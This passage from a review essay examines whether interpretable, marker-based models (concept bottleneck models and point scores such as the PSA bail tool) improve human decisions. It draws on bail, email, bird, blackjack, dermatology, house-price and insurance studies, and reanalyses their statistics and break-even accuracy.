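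Despite this uncertainty, following the PSA alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions did. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge set it in about 25%. The two did not clearly differ in false negatives. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) published the study under the same title, with results for new arrests. In those results, the PSA's overall error rate was significantly higher than the judge's only for non-white arrestees.

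How much worse the PSA was depends on how bad we consider each error. For new arrests, the judge alone was clearly better if one unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one arrest after a signature bond. Below that ratio, we can't tell from the data which was better. The researchers tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the PSA was clearly better.

They also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an older general-purpose language model, and asked it to choose between cash bail and a signature bond. It too would have set much more unnecessary cash bail than the judge. This result is weak evidence of what a model trained for the task could do with the same facts.

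All of these figures are interim. The 2025 paper uses only about 40% of the enrolled cases, and its results are meant to illustrate the statistical method ahead of the final analysis, although Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) delivered a final report on the trial to Dane County in January 2024. The county had planned to print the PSA for every eligible detained defendant from 3 January 2020, according to a memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019).

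### Why an open score may not have helped

The PSA has nearly everything that advocates of marker-based classifiers ask for. Its markers have plain meanings, its points are public, and anyone can trace a recommendation back to the facts. Several possible reasons could explain why this transparency didn't produce better decisions.

The printout contained little new information. APPR says judges normally consider the PSA's inputs anyway, and in the odd-numbered cases the judge sometimes had some of these facts from other sources. The PSA mainly added a consistent way to combine them, which is the kind of help Dawes thought experts need.

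The judge also had information that the PSA did not include. The police officer's account might describe a drunken argument or a planned attack, and the PSA could record either as a current violent charge. A judge who takes such facts into account can reasonably depart from the recommendation.

A third reason is that a judge rarely has a useful correction to make. A radiologist can correct a network that mistakes a shadow for a bone spur, but a missed hearing is a matter of record. Suppose the 21-year-old missed his because he was in hospital, and the court issued a warrant for him that day. Under the definition in APPR's *How the PSA Works*, this counts as a missed hearing. Without it, his scores would be 3 and 4 and the recommendation would be a signature bond. The judge may think a hospital stay has no bearing on whether he will turn up next time, but the factor is correct as recorded.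 She can only overrule the recommendation as a whole, which she could also have done with an opaque score, although the list of factors does at least show her that the missed hearing changed the recommendation.

The trial can't confirm any of these explanations because it tested the scores, the recommendation and the factors together on one printout. No group saw a recommendation without the factors, so we don't know whether that would have led to better or worse decisions.

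### Was the score too weak or too harsh?

The opposing reading is that the problem was the judge's poor advice, not the score's openness, and that a judge loses little by ignoring a weak score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, that found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. By comparison, 2HELPS2B reached about 0.8.

Even a score with an excellent AUC could lead to bad recommendations if the rule recommended bail too readily, because AUC depends only on how the score ranks people. Imai and colleagues concluded that the recommendations may be unnecessarily severe unless a county puts very high weight on preventing new crimes. Dane County could have made its rule more lenient by raising the cut-off from 5 to 6, without changing the factors or the points.

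In their 2021 paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for rules that could improve on the existing ones and were unlikely to do worse. If a new violent arrest wasn't considered too harmful, they could improve the violence flag by applying it to fewer people. For the bail recommendation, the data were too noisy to justify any change.

Harshness can't fully explain the result, because the judge could see the two scores and was free to apply a more lenient cut-off. Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for the best policy on when to show the PSA. For new arrests, the best policy was to show it only for people with a violence flag and fairly high scores, which lowered the judge's error rate by just one percentage point compared with never showing it. Because even the best policy helped so little, the score was probably of little use to this judge.

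Research on other courts gives each side some support. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study in which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a more complex model on bail cases and simulated what would happen if courts followed it. In the simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7% or detention by up to 41.9%. This suggests that a stronger score could beat judges, at least if they followed it. In another study, of 62 judges, Victoria Angelova and colleagues found that some judges did better than the algorithm when they overruled it. Facts the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances, helped to predict these judges' decisions. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although such an address was not a particularly good predictor of misconduct.

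Two experiments could separate the explanations. In the first, judges would receive the same kind of printout with either the current PSA or a more accurate and more lenient score. If the new score improved their decisions, the old score was the problem. In the second, all judges would get the same recommendation, but only half would see the factors behind it. Judges could also write down why they overruled a recommendation, so that researchers could check whether those reasons predicted what defendants went on to do. Any such trial would need more than one judge, because the Dane County result may partly reflect one person's habits.

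### Two facts against a commercial tool

Some researchers doubt that any tool of this kind can add much. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that someone will reoffend, and its vendor publishes little about how it works. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) compared it with a formula that used only a person's age and number of past convictions. Both were right about two thirds of the time on defendants from one Florida county. People recruited online, who read a short description of each defendant, did about as well.

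Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think these recruits probably performed well because of how the study was set up. The recruits learned after each prediction whether it was right, which judges don't, and studies without such feedback found considerably lower accuracy. The descriptions also listed the relevant facts, while a judge has to pick them out of police reports and victims' statements.

These replies don't undermine the two-fact formula. Rudin would predict its success, because the outcome is noisy and the data are a short table of meaningful columns. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi likewise find mixed evidence that machine learning beats older methods in predicting crime. But equal accuracy at a single cut-off doesn't show that two tools rank people equally well or give equally good probabilities. The outcome measure is also imperfect, since the police never learn of many crimes.

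If age and past convictions contain most of the useful information, a judge who knows both already has most of what such a score provides, but she may base her decision on other facts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an experiment on bail decisions in which a two-factor rule best described the choices of 75.5% of participants. Such a rule is as simple as Dressel and Farid's formula, but it predicts well only if the judge uses the right two facts.

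### Small effects in other courts

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They selected studies through targeted searches and their own knowledge of the field, so they may have missed some. Most of the evidence is American, and the Dane County trial is the only randomised field trial they found.

The rest of the evidence is weaker. A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies found that the odds of incarceration were 37% lower where courts used risk tools. That is a substantial difference, enough to cut an incarceration rate of 30% to about 21%. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and courts that adopt a risk tool often change other practices at the same time. In one laboratory experiment, people changed their prediction after seeing an algorithm's advice in only 7% of cases. In another,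 advice made people more accurate, but they still did worse than the algorithm alone.

The review found no sign that judges follow these tools blindly. In Virginia, the influence of a sentencing tool declined over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say the evidence can't show whether the effects are small because of the particular tools tested, most of which use older statistical methods, or whether more advanced models would change judges' decisions more.

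## Phishing emails, sparrows and blackjack: direct tests with users

The bail trial couldn't show whether the nine factors helped, because the judge always saw them together with the recommendation. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* They had 705 people classify either emails or bird photographs. Some worked without help, some saw a model's answer, some saw the answer with its marker scores, and some could also change the scores and watch the model recalculate. The participants were paid volunteers rather than professionals, but no other experiment covered here compares all four conditions.

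### A familiar task and an unfamiliar one

In the first study, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. Most people have practice at this, but they can disagree about the markers. In the second, 342 people had to tell Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows. Few people know these birds, but anyone can check a marker such as whether the chest is striped.

| | Emails | Birds |
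|---|---|---|
| Markers for one answer | Fraudulent: problem alert, time pressure, attachment to open | Le Conte's: warm-coloured eyebrow, warm-coloured chest, plain sides |
| Markers for the other | Legitimate: update notification, operational tone, request for a reply | Savannah: crested head, white throat, striped chest |

Two of the researchers independently recorded which markers were present in the test items. They agreed on 90% of the bird markers and 74% of the email markers. If each marker were present half the time, kappa would be 0.80 for the birds and 0.48 for the emails.

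Both models were concept bottleneck models, and the researchers had trained the scorer and classifier independently. The screen showed each marker as a box, which was blue if the model had detected the marker and grey if not. Each box represented a score between −1 and 1, so two emails with the same blue boxes could get different answers. Clicking a box replaced its score with the opposite extreme, −1 or 1, and a second click restored the original. Participants could therefore overrule the model on a marker, but they couldn't confirm its judgement when the score was close to 0.

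Each participant classified ten items. The model got eight of them right, so copying it would have given a score of 80%. Participants never learned whether an answer was correct, and the five most accurate people in each condition won £5.

Bogani and colleagues removed the senders' addresses from the emails because no marker covered them. A strange address would have let people spot a fraud without using the markers, which would have made the groups harder to compare. But people can also use such outside evidence to catch a model's mistakes. The experiment therefore tests how well people use marker scores when they have little other evidence to add.

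### How much the markers added

| Share of answers correct | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and markers | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable markers | 83% | 83% |

On emails, all three aided groups did better than the unaided group and did not differ significantly from one another. On birds, only the two groups with markers did significantly better than the unaided group. This doesn't establish that markers help more than the answer alone, because the difference between 79% and 82% or 83% could also be due to chance.

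On the emails that the model got wrong, people who saw only its answer classified 55% correctly, compared with 68% for people who also saw the markers. The averages don't show this difference, which is the effect that advocates of marker-based classifiers hope for.

The result is fragile, though, because it depends on only six emails. Its p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the markers had no effect) was 0.047, just under the usual limit of 0.05. The group with editable markers saw the same boxes but did not do significantly better than the answer-only group. The regression results imply that unaided people got roughly two thirds of these emails right. So the markers seem to have undone some of the harm from the model's wrong answers, without making people better at these emails than they were on their own.

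There was no such protection on birds. When the model was right, people were correct 74% of the time without help, 85% with only the model's answer, and 89% to 90% with markers. When the model was wrong, people with editable markers were correct 60% of the time. The published averages imply about 70% for unaided people, 55% for those who saw only the answer, and 50% for those who saw markers they couldn't edit. These differences are not statistically significant and come from only four photographs. The markers evidently helped on birds because people accepted more of the model's correct answers, and they may have accepted more of its wrong ones too.

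The instructions could also explain the bird results. Everyone saw three example photographs of each species, but only the marker groups read a list of six features and the species each one indicates. That list would help people identify sparrows even without the model. To find out how much the model's scores added, Bogani and colleagues would have needed a group that received the list but no scores.

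### Who changed the scores

About a third of the people who could edit the markers never did (31 of 87 on emails and 30 of 86 on birds). On average, each person made about seven edits on emails and ten on birds, out of 60 boxes.

People were fairly good at choosing which marker scores to change. They edited 22% of the wrong scores and 9% of the correct ones on emails, and 33% and 5% on birds. These figures include people who made no edits. Among those who made any, the share of wrong scores edited works out at about a third on emails and half on birds, so even they left many errors in place.

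Editing markers was associated with better decisions only on birds. People classified 88% of birds correctly when they had changed at least one marker and 79% when they hadn't. On emails, the figures were 82% and 83%, respectively.

A likely reason is that correcting the markers could improve the bird model much more than the email model. The bird model identified 81.4% of test photographs with its own scores and all of them with the true marker values. As in the earlier bird study, all birds of a species had the same marker labels, and Bogani and colleagues had chosen six markers on which the two species differ, so a single true value is enough to identify the bird. The email model was right 92.3% of the time with its own scores and about 93% with the true values. Its scorer found only 7% of the emails labelled as asking the reader to open an attachment, but correcting all six markers would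 have changed few answers.

Two of the bird markers also had misleading names. The researchers had reworded the dataset's labels to make them clearer to participants, but in these cases they changed the meaning. The scorer for "crested head" was trained on labels for a brown crown, and the scorer for "warm-coloured eyebrow" was trained on labels for the colour of the nape, the back of the neck. A participant who saw no crest could therefore have turned off a score that was correct for a brown crown.

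### Are people who edit simply more careful?

After excluding the people who never edited, Bogani and colleagues found that the remaining bird group was 86% accurate. This was significantly better than the 79% of the answer-only group (p = 0.049), but not significantly better than the group that saw the markers but could not change them.

This comparison favours the editors. People who click on boxes are probably more careful than average, while the answer-only group still includes its least careful members. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that it can't explain everything, because dropping the non-editors from the email study brought no comparable improvement. But dropping them did help somewhat on emails, where the odds of a correct answer rose from 1.65 to 2.04 times those of unaided people. On birds, the odds rose from 1.98 to 2.69 times those of unaided people.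 Part of the gain on birds is therefore probably due to who was left in the group.

Comparing the same people's answers on different photographs gives better evidence. Among people who made at least one edit, the odds of a correct answer were nearly three times as high on the photographs where they made an edit, after adjusting for each photograph's difficulty. This doesn't prove that the edit helped. Someone who notices a striped chest that the model missed may click on the box and also recognise the species, but they would have recognised it without the box.

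Participants rated their trust in the model on eight statements, and the overall scores did not differ significantly between the aided groups. After people who had edited no markers were excluded, one statement stood out in both studies. Those who had edited markers were less inclined than the answer-only group to agree that the system "can perform the task better than a novice human user". On a seven-point scale, the editors' median was 3.5 for emails and 4 for birds, compared with 4 and 5 in the answer-only group. The editors' lower ratings may be sensible, since people who inspect the markers see mistakes that the answer-only group can't.

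Visible mistakes can also make people less likely to accept a correct answer. In an exploratory analysis of the bird study, Bogani and colleagues looked only at photographs the model had classified correctly. Each additional wrong marker lowered the estimated odds of following the model by 28% among people who couldn't edit, but made little difference among those who could. The difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.042), but the 28% estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero.

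### Blackjack with a good model and a worse one

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave 104 people, mostly university staff and students, a model that recommended moves in blackjack. In this card game, a player draws cards to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. The researchers counted a move as correct if it matched a published strategy guide, even if the player then lost.

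The researchers trained two models for the blackjack test. The more accurate one recommended the correct move 98.9% of the time. The other often misread aces and sevens because they looked different on the cards it was trained on. Its marker scores were 96.4% correct, but the few errors were enough to lower its share of correct moves to 81.3%.

Each model had four groups of 13 players. The first group saw only the recommended move, and the second also saw marker scores. The third could change the scores with sliders, and the fourth also had heat maps. The table gives the average share of correct moves.

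| | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Markers shown | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Editable, player made no edits | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Editable, player made edits | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Editable with heat maps, no edits | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| Editable with heat maps, edits | 83.4% | 86.6% |

The two groups that saw the markers did better than the two that saw only the move (p = 0.042). They also agreed with the model more often, as the bird participants did. Players could have beaten every group in the table by copying the accurate model, so persuading them to follow it was bound to help.

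The evidence is weaker than the p-value makes it look. Furby and colleagues used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.084, and they report several such tests without correcting for the number of tests. The groups also differed in more than the ability to edit. According to Furby's doctoral thesis, *Interpreting Concept Models For Effective Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), players who could not edit saw only three markers, while those who could edit had the full list. A shorter list may be easier to use, which might explain why the group with three markers and the accurate model did best.

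The option to edit did not significantly improve accuracy. In the table, players who edited did better than those who didn't only when they had the less accurate model. This makes sense because the more accurate model made few mistakes to correct. However, some of these subgroups contain only a few people.

Edits did bring the players and the models into closer agreement. Players changed at least one score on 60 moves. Their choice matched the model's first recommendation on 46 of these moves and its last on 50. Furby and colleagues also counted a match with any recommendation the model gave during the move, which raised the total to 52, or 87%. This was significantly higher than the 77% on moves without edits (p = 0.041). However, this measure is generous, because a player who adjusts the sliders until the model recommends the move she already wanted to make counts as agreeing with it, even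 though she has learned nothing from it.

### Twelve clinicians and ten skin photographs

Furby and colleagues also tested a skin model with 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each looked at ten photographs and chose between melanoma and seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model scored 22 markers, such as "plaque", "scale" and "brown", and classified seven of the ten photographs correctly. All the clinicians could edit the scores, and half also saw heat maps.

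The clinicians' average accuracy was 78.3%. It was 81.7% for those with heat maps and 75.0% for those without, a gap that could easily be due to chance in such small groups. The seven who made edits and the five who didn't were almost equally accurate, at 78.6% and 78.0%.

Every clinician saw both the model's answer and the markers, so the study can't show whether either one helped. They also had only one photograph of each case and no patient history.

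When clinicians left the markers alone, they agreed with the model on 82% of photographs. When they edited the markers, they agreed with its original answer on 66%. Furby and colleagues think that editing helped clinicians trust the model about as much as it deserved, since 66% is close to its 70% accuracy. It is at least as likely that disagreement led to the editing, because a doctor who disagrees with a diagnosis has more reason to change the scores. The similar percentages also don't show that clinicians rejected the model's errors, because two people can each agree with it 66% of the time while rejecting quite different answers, some of them correct.

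*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested an interactive system that shows how much each feature contributed to a prediction. The users were kidney specialists and obstetricians. Their diagnoses did not become significantly more accurate, but the clinicians became more confident in them. Senior clinicians checked the system's output much more actively than junior ones.

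### Why a better marker score may not improve the answer

In the simulation by Koh and colleagues, correcting just two scores made the knee model considerably more accurate. Real users' edits helped much less. In the skin study and with the less accurate blackjack model, they mostly improved the marker scores or left them about as good as before. The model's answers improved only with that blackjack model. In the skin study, the answers mostly stayed as good as before or got worse.

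Leakage can't be the main reason, because the classifiers in both studies had learned from true marker values. But many edits were not meant as corrections. Furby and colleagues classed an edit as a correction if the user moved a slider once, to one end or close to it. By that definition, only 83 of the 243 edits in blackjack and 48 of the 93 in the skin study were corrections. In the other cases, people tried intermediate values or moved the same slider several times, apparently to see how the model's output would change. Players with the accurate model did this more than players with the other one. People can learn how a model works from such experiments, but a score left at 0.6 afterwards describes a card poorly.

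Correcting a marker score may not change the model's answer, even when the correction is right. Only 29 of the 243 edits in blackjack and 14 of the 93 in the skin study changed the answer. A single edit may be too small to move the result across the cut-off, as with the drainage score in the bridge example, or the user may have picked a marker that has little influence on this model's answer. The users had no list of weights because the second step was a small neural network.

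People may also judge the importance of markers differently from the model. Furby describes an experiment in which 30 people chose the markers they considered relevant for identifying birds. A classifier limited to their choices did worse than one that used markers selected by the model.

Correcting only some of the errors can also do harm, as with the bone-spur and narrowing scores. If the dealer's card is a seven and the model misreads it as a ten, two yes/no markers are wrong: "the dealer has a ten" is on and "the dealer has a seven" is off. A player who switches on only the seven makes the marker scores more accurate, but the classifier then receives a single card that is both a seven and a ten. That combination never appeared in its training data, so its recommendation could be anything. The player also has to switch off the ten. The program in the knee study could correct every score,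 but people usually stop after two or three.

Two more experiments in Furby's review suggest that the kind of marker matters. In one, 20 people used a system that recommends documents and could edit the topics it inferred from their reading. Their edits improved the recommendations by 20% to 47%. In the other, 150 people checked an image classifier's answers, and some could choose which parts of the image it should examine. Those who could choose were right 73.6% of the time, compared with 72.7% for those who could not. Readers know what they want to read better than a model can infer it, so their edits are nearly always right, but people have no such advantage in choosing which parts of an image a classifier should examine.

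### When markers are most likely to help

Bogani and colleagues conclude that markers are more likely to help when users are unsure of the answer, when the markers are easy to see, and when users change them. Participants' confidence ratings fit the first condition. They gave the highest rating to 25% of their email answers but only 12% of their bird answers, although unaided accuracy was nearly the same on both tasks.

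Two tasks can't show which condition matters, because the bird task was less familiar and also had clearer markers. Correct markers could also improve the bird model more than the other model. A follow-up could pair familiar objects with clear markers and unfamiliar ones with vague markers. It could also require randomly chosen participants to review every marker, which would remove the doubt about whether participants who edit markers are simply more careful.

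The participants are another reason for caution. They were British crowd workers who earned £1.30, and their mistakes harmed nobody. In the bird study, the researchers excluded 38% of recruits, mostly for failing attention checks. The unaided group lost more than half its members this way. Those who remained were probably unusually attentive, so the study may understate how much the model helped. After the first 400 people, the researchers also stopped assigning participants entirely at random, to fill the depleted groups, but the results were the same for those 400 alone.

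## When a less accurate but clearer model gives better joint decisions

Bogani and colleagues kept the model the same and changed what people could see of it, but an organisation buying a system must choose between a marker-based classifier and an unrestricted model that may be more accurate. The table lists the results from the seven cases that bear on this choice. A dash means the studies contain no such result.

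| Case | Markers | Scorer | Classifier | Marker model v unrestricted model | Check on the scores | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 8 traits of style | Prompted language model | Tree ensemble | – | – | – |
| Exam answers | 15 statements | Language model | Weighted sum | QWK 0.72 v 0.78 | Seven raters, QWK 0.53 to 0.89 | – |
| Knee X-rays | 10 findings | Trained network | Small neural network | RMSE 0.418 v 0.441 (lower is better) | Radiologists' records | Simulated corrections only |
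| Seizures | 6 findings | EEG reader | Point score | – | Kappa 0.42 between raters on similar patterns | Monitoring about 15% shorter, no control group |
| Melanoma, first study | 10 criteria | Trained network | Two or more criteria | 81% v 80% | Overlap with clinicians as low as between clinicians | 73.2% v 72.3% with the diagnosis alone |
| Bail | 9 facts | Court staff, from records | Point score | – | – | No significant change in errors |
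| Emails | 6 cues | Trained classifiers | Weighted sum | – | F1 0.14 to 0.91, against machine-made labels | 83% v 81% with the answer alone |

Only three rows of the table include an accuracy comparison. The marker models roughly matched their rivals on knees and melanomas, where specialists already use the markers to grade or diagnose. The exam system was less accurate than its rival, but a language model had written its markers without seeing the grades, while the rival had the official rubric. The peer-review detector has the highest accuracy in the table, 99.61%, but its row has dashes in three columns.

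The gains in the last column are small in both the melanoma study and the email study. Clinicians who saw the criteria accepted more of the model's mistakes, but volunteers who saw the email markers accepted fewer.

None of the seven cases had one group use a marker model and another use a more accurate unrestricted model, so we can only estimate how such a comparison would turn out.

### How much accuracy the markers are worth

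Let p be the model's accuracy, r the share of cases people get right when the model is right, and w the share they get right when it is wrong. Then

joint accuracy = p × r + (1 − p) × w.

The email model was right 80% of the time. People who saw only its answer were right in 55% of the cases it got wrong (w) and 81% of cases overall, so they must have been right in 87.5% of the cases it got right (r). People who also saw the markers had a w of 68% and an overall accuracy of 83%, which makes their r 86.75%. Seeing the markers lowered people's accuracy by less than 1 point when the model was right and raised it by 13 points when the model was wrong.

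Now suppose that the marker model were less accurate but people responded to it in the same way. They would do as well as the answer-only group when

0.8675p + 0.68(1 − p) = 0.81,

which gives p ≈ 0.69. A marker model that was right 69% of the time would then lead to decisions as good as those made with an opaque model that was right 80% of the time.

A shorter calculation gives the same result. Each extra point of model accuracy raises joint accuracy by r − w points, which is about 0.19 for the people who saw the markers. Their two-point advantage therefore offsets a loss of 2/0.19, or about 11 points, in model accuracy. If people copied the model every time, r would be 100% and w would be zero, so each point the model lost would lower joint accuracy by a full point.

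The same calculation works for the bird photographs and, roughly, for the first melanoma study.

| | r and w, answer only | r and w, with markers | Model's accuracy | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 87.5%, 55% | 86.75%, 68% | 80% | 69% |
| Birds, fixed markers | 85%, 55% | 90%, 50% | 80% | 73% |
| Birds, editable markers | 85%, 55% | 89%, 60% | 80% | 66% |
| Melanoma | 80%, 37% | 82%, 32% | 81% | 80% |

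The editable bird markers would pay for a loss of about 14 points, and the melanoma criteria for only about one.

These calculations are only illustrative. The overall difference between 81% and 83% on emails was not statistically significant, and both figures for w come from the same six emails. Rounding in the published percentages alone could put the email break-even point anywhere between 64% and 75%.

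People would also behave differently with a worse model. Unaided volunteers got 76% of the emails right, so a model at 69% would be less accurate than its users. Those who noticed would rely on it less, which would lower r and raise w. A worse model might also make more visible mistakes in its marker scores, and in the bird task such mistakes may have discouraged people from accepting correct answers.

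The blackjack experiment by Furby and colleagues comes closest to a direct test because it used two models of different accuracy. One group of players saw only the better model's moves, and another saw the worse model's markers. The worse model was nearly 18 points less accurate, but joint accuracy was only three points lower in the group that used it. The opaque, more accurate model still led to better joint decisions, though with 13 players in each group, even that ordering is uncertain.

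The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad. An editor who thinks a false accusation is much worse than a missed machine-written review should calculate joint accuracy separately for human and machine-written reviews, then weight the two kinds of error. The researchers in the bail trial did something similar when they asked how bad unnecessary cash bail was compared with a new arrest.

### Overruling the model rightly and wrongly

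An organisation may want the person and the model to be more accurate together than either is alone, which researchers call synergy. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) work out the conditions for synergy in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*

Suppose that a doctor never abandons a diagnosis on which she and the model agree. Her final answers can then differ from the model's only where she overrules it, so

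joint accuracy − model's accuracy = share of cases rightly overruled − share wrongly overruled.

By the same reasoning, she does better with the model than without it if deferring to it corrects her mistakes more often than it introduces new ones, and synergy requires both this condition and the previous one.

Campagner and colleagues applied these conditions to seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the answer from a real or simulated AI system, and made a final decision. The middle columns show numbers of decisions.

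| Study | Overruled the model rightly / wrongly | Gave way rightly / wrongly | Clinicians alone | Model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 202 / 238 | 46 / 21 | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| Heart traces | 71 / 102 | 71 / 12 | 59% | 70% | 66% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 410 / 649 | 376 / 75 | 73% | 83% | 78% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 336 / 350 | 184 / 61 | 78% | 81% | 80% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 494 / 345 | 174 / 141 | 83% | 80% | 84% |
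| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 954 / 251 | 827 / 540 | 77% | 73% | 80% |
| Spinal X-rays | 45 / 9 | 38 / 5 | 79% | 78% | 88% |

Only the last three studies show synergy. In the other four, the model was more accurate than the clinicians, who were wrong more often than right when they overruled it. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong model discourages people from correcting it.

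Their own counts suggest that clinicians lost far more by keeping wrong diagnoses when the model was right. In those four studies, clinicians who began with the right diagnosis and then saw a wrong one kept the right one 85% to 91% of the time. In the MRI study, clinicians kept a wrong diagnosis 238 times when the model was right, and gave up a right diagnosis only 21 times. Having to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the model's may have made them more stubborn.

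The clinicians in these four studies mainly needed a good reason to accept the model's correct answers, whereas advocates of markers mostly hope that markers will expose its mistakes, as they may have done with the emails. The bird markers seem to have given volunteers such a reason, but the volunteers knew little about sparrows and had no professional judgement to defend.

### Mistakes in predictable places

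Knowing where a model tends to fail makes it easier to judge when to overrule it. For this reason, *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) argues that predictable performance may be worth a slight loss of accuracy.

Suppose one model is right in 90 cases out of 100, and the ten it gets wrong look like the rest. A user who accepts every answer is right 90 times. A second model is right in only 85, but all 15 of its mistakes fall among 30 cases that share a feature she can recognise. If she accepts the other 70 answers and solves the 30 cases herself with 80% accuracy, she is right 70 + 24 = 94 times. Her result would be the same if the second model were wrong in all 30 of those cases, because she ignores its answers there.

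The paper therefore proposes training models to maximise the expected value of the team's decisions, given the user's skill and the cost of mistakes. It reports improvements on real datasets, but it calculates them for a hypothetical user who either accepts the model's recommendation or solves the task alone. Real users may accept the wrong recommendations.

Markers could make failures easier to predict. A teacher who knows that AnalyticScore often mislabels partial paraphrases can check those labels and leave the rest. This helps only if she notices the warning signs, and people do not always notice them.

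### House prices: seeing the formula and missing the mistake

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predictions. The model used either all eight facts or only two, bathrooms and floor area. Only some participants saw the model's weights.

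People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people with an opaque eight-feature model followed theirs, although following them more closely would have improved their results. On ordinary apartments, people with a model did better than people without one but worse than the model itself.

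To test whether people would catch a serious mistake, the researchers invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was much too high. In the first experiment, people who could see the model's weights stayed closer to that price than people who couldn't. The second experiment used prices typical of the whole United States instead of New York's and gave the same result.

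This is a problem for Rudin's argument that users of a transparent model can see what it leaves out and allow for it. The participants had the weight for bathrooms and the number of bedrooms on the same screen, but seeing the weight apparently made them less likely to object.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that information overload is the cause, and their later experiments support this. In the third, people estimated every price before they learned about the model, and those who then saw its weights corrected its mistakes better than people who saw the weights in the first two experiments. In the fourth, seeing the weights was essentially no disadvantage for people who also saw a note saying the apartment was unusual. People found the model hardest to simulate when it used eight features and its formula was visible.

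These experiments test only the second step of a marker-based classifier, the formula that combines the marker scores. The number of bathrooms was a fact, so participants had no wrong marker scores to catch. Seeing that a model has missed a striped chest in a bird photograph is easier than noticing that a formula handles two facts badly. The results apply more directly to the bail score, where the facts are usually correct and the judge has to decide whether the formula suits the case.

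They also suggest two easy changes to a marker display: flagging unusual combinations and asking users for their own judgement first. The second may not be enough, because clinicians in the four studies without synergy also gave their own judgement first.

### A language model confined to permitted features

Kenny and Shah (2024), in *Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability*, measured how much accuracy a language model loses when it is limited to features that people have defined. They worked with a car insurer whose staff must base decisions on specific grounds, such as whether a driver ran a red light, and not on the driver's nationality.

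They started with BERT, a fairly small language model, trained to classify accident descriptions by whether the insured driver is liable, is not liable or shares the liability. A domain expert defined eight markers, four for each driver: at fault, not at fault, took defensive action, and took no defensive action. Two outside companies then labelled the sentences that showed these markers in 2,000 descriptions.

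For each marker, the system compares every sentence of a new description with the average of that marker's labelled examples, and the closest match sets the marker's score. A weighted sum turns the eight scores into a verdict. Before training, an industry expert set each weight to +1 or −1. Training could change a weight's size but not its sign, so "Insured driver at fault" could never count against liability.

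Kenny and Shah repeated the test on a public collection of beer reviews. The table also shows how often the correct marker scored highest on sentences that people had labelled.

| | Accuracy, insurance | Correct marker first | Accuracy, beer | Correct marker first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted model | 68.7% | – | 84.2% | – |
| Markers, each sentence read alone | 60.8% | 45.9% | 77.4% | 44.3% |
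| Markers, sentences read in context (most accurate version) | 66.3% | 19.8% | 85.1% | 20.4% |

They prefer the version that reads each sentence alone, which lost an average of 7.34 points. Reading the sentences in context recovered most of the loss on insurance and all of it on beer, but the marker scores then matched the human labels less than half as often. A buyer choosing on accuracy alone would pick the version with the least reliable explanations.

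Even the preferred version has weak markers. "Insured driver at fault" nearly restates the question the classifier has to answer, and an adjuster can't check it as easily as a red light. Kenny and Shah chose broad markers so they would apply to many kinds of accident. The two labelling companies picked the same marker and exactly the same words only 2.65% of the time. Agreement was 61.2% if one company's passage could contain the other's.

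Eight of the insurer's adjusters then tried the system. Each classified eight real descriptions, four of them with the system's verdict and one highlighted sentence. Together they made one mistake in 64 classifications, so the help could hardly have made them more accurate. They averaged 110 seconds with help and 123 without, a difference well within the margin of error.

Kenny and Shah report a statistically significant effect on speed, but their test compares the five adjusters who got faster with the three who got slower. Two groups sorted by an outcome will differ on that outcome even if the system has no effect.

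They conclude that people benefit from the restricted model despite its lower accuracy. The study can't establish this, because no adjuster used the unrestricted model. Their legal argument is better. If an insurer may not use an opaque model, the only alternative to a marker model is no model, so the seven-point difference in accuracy is irrelevant.

### What the pooled experiments show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, measured as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

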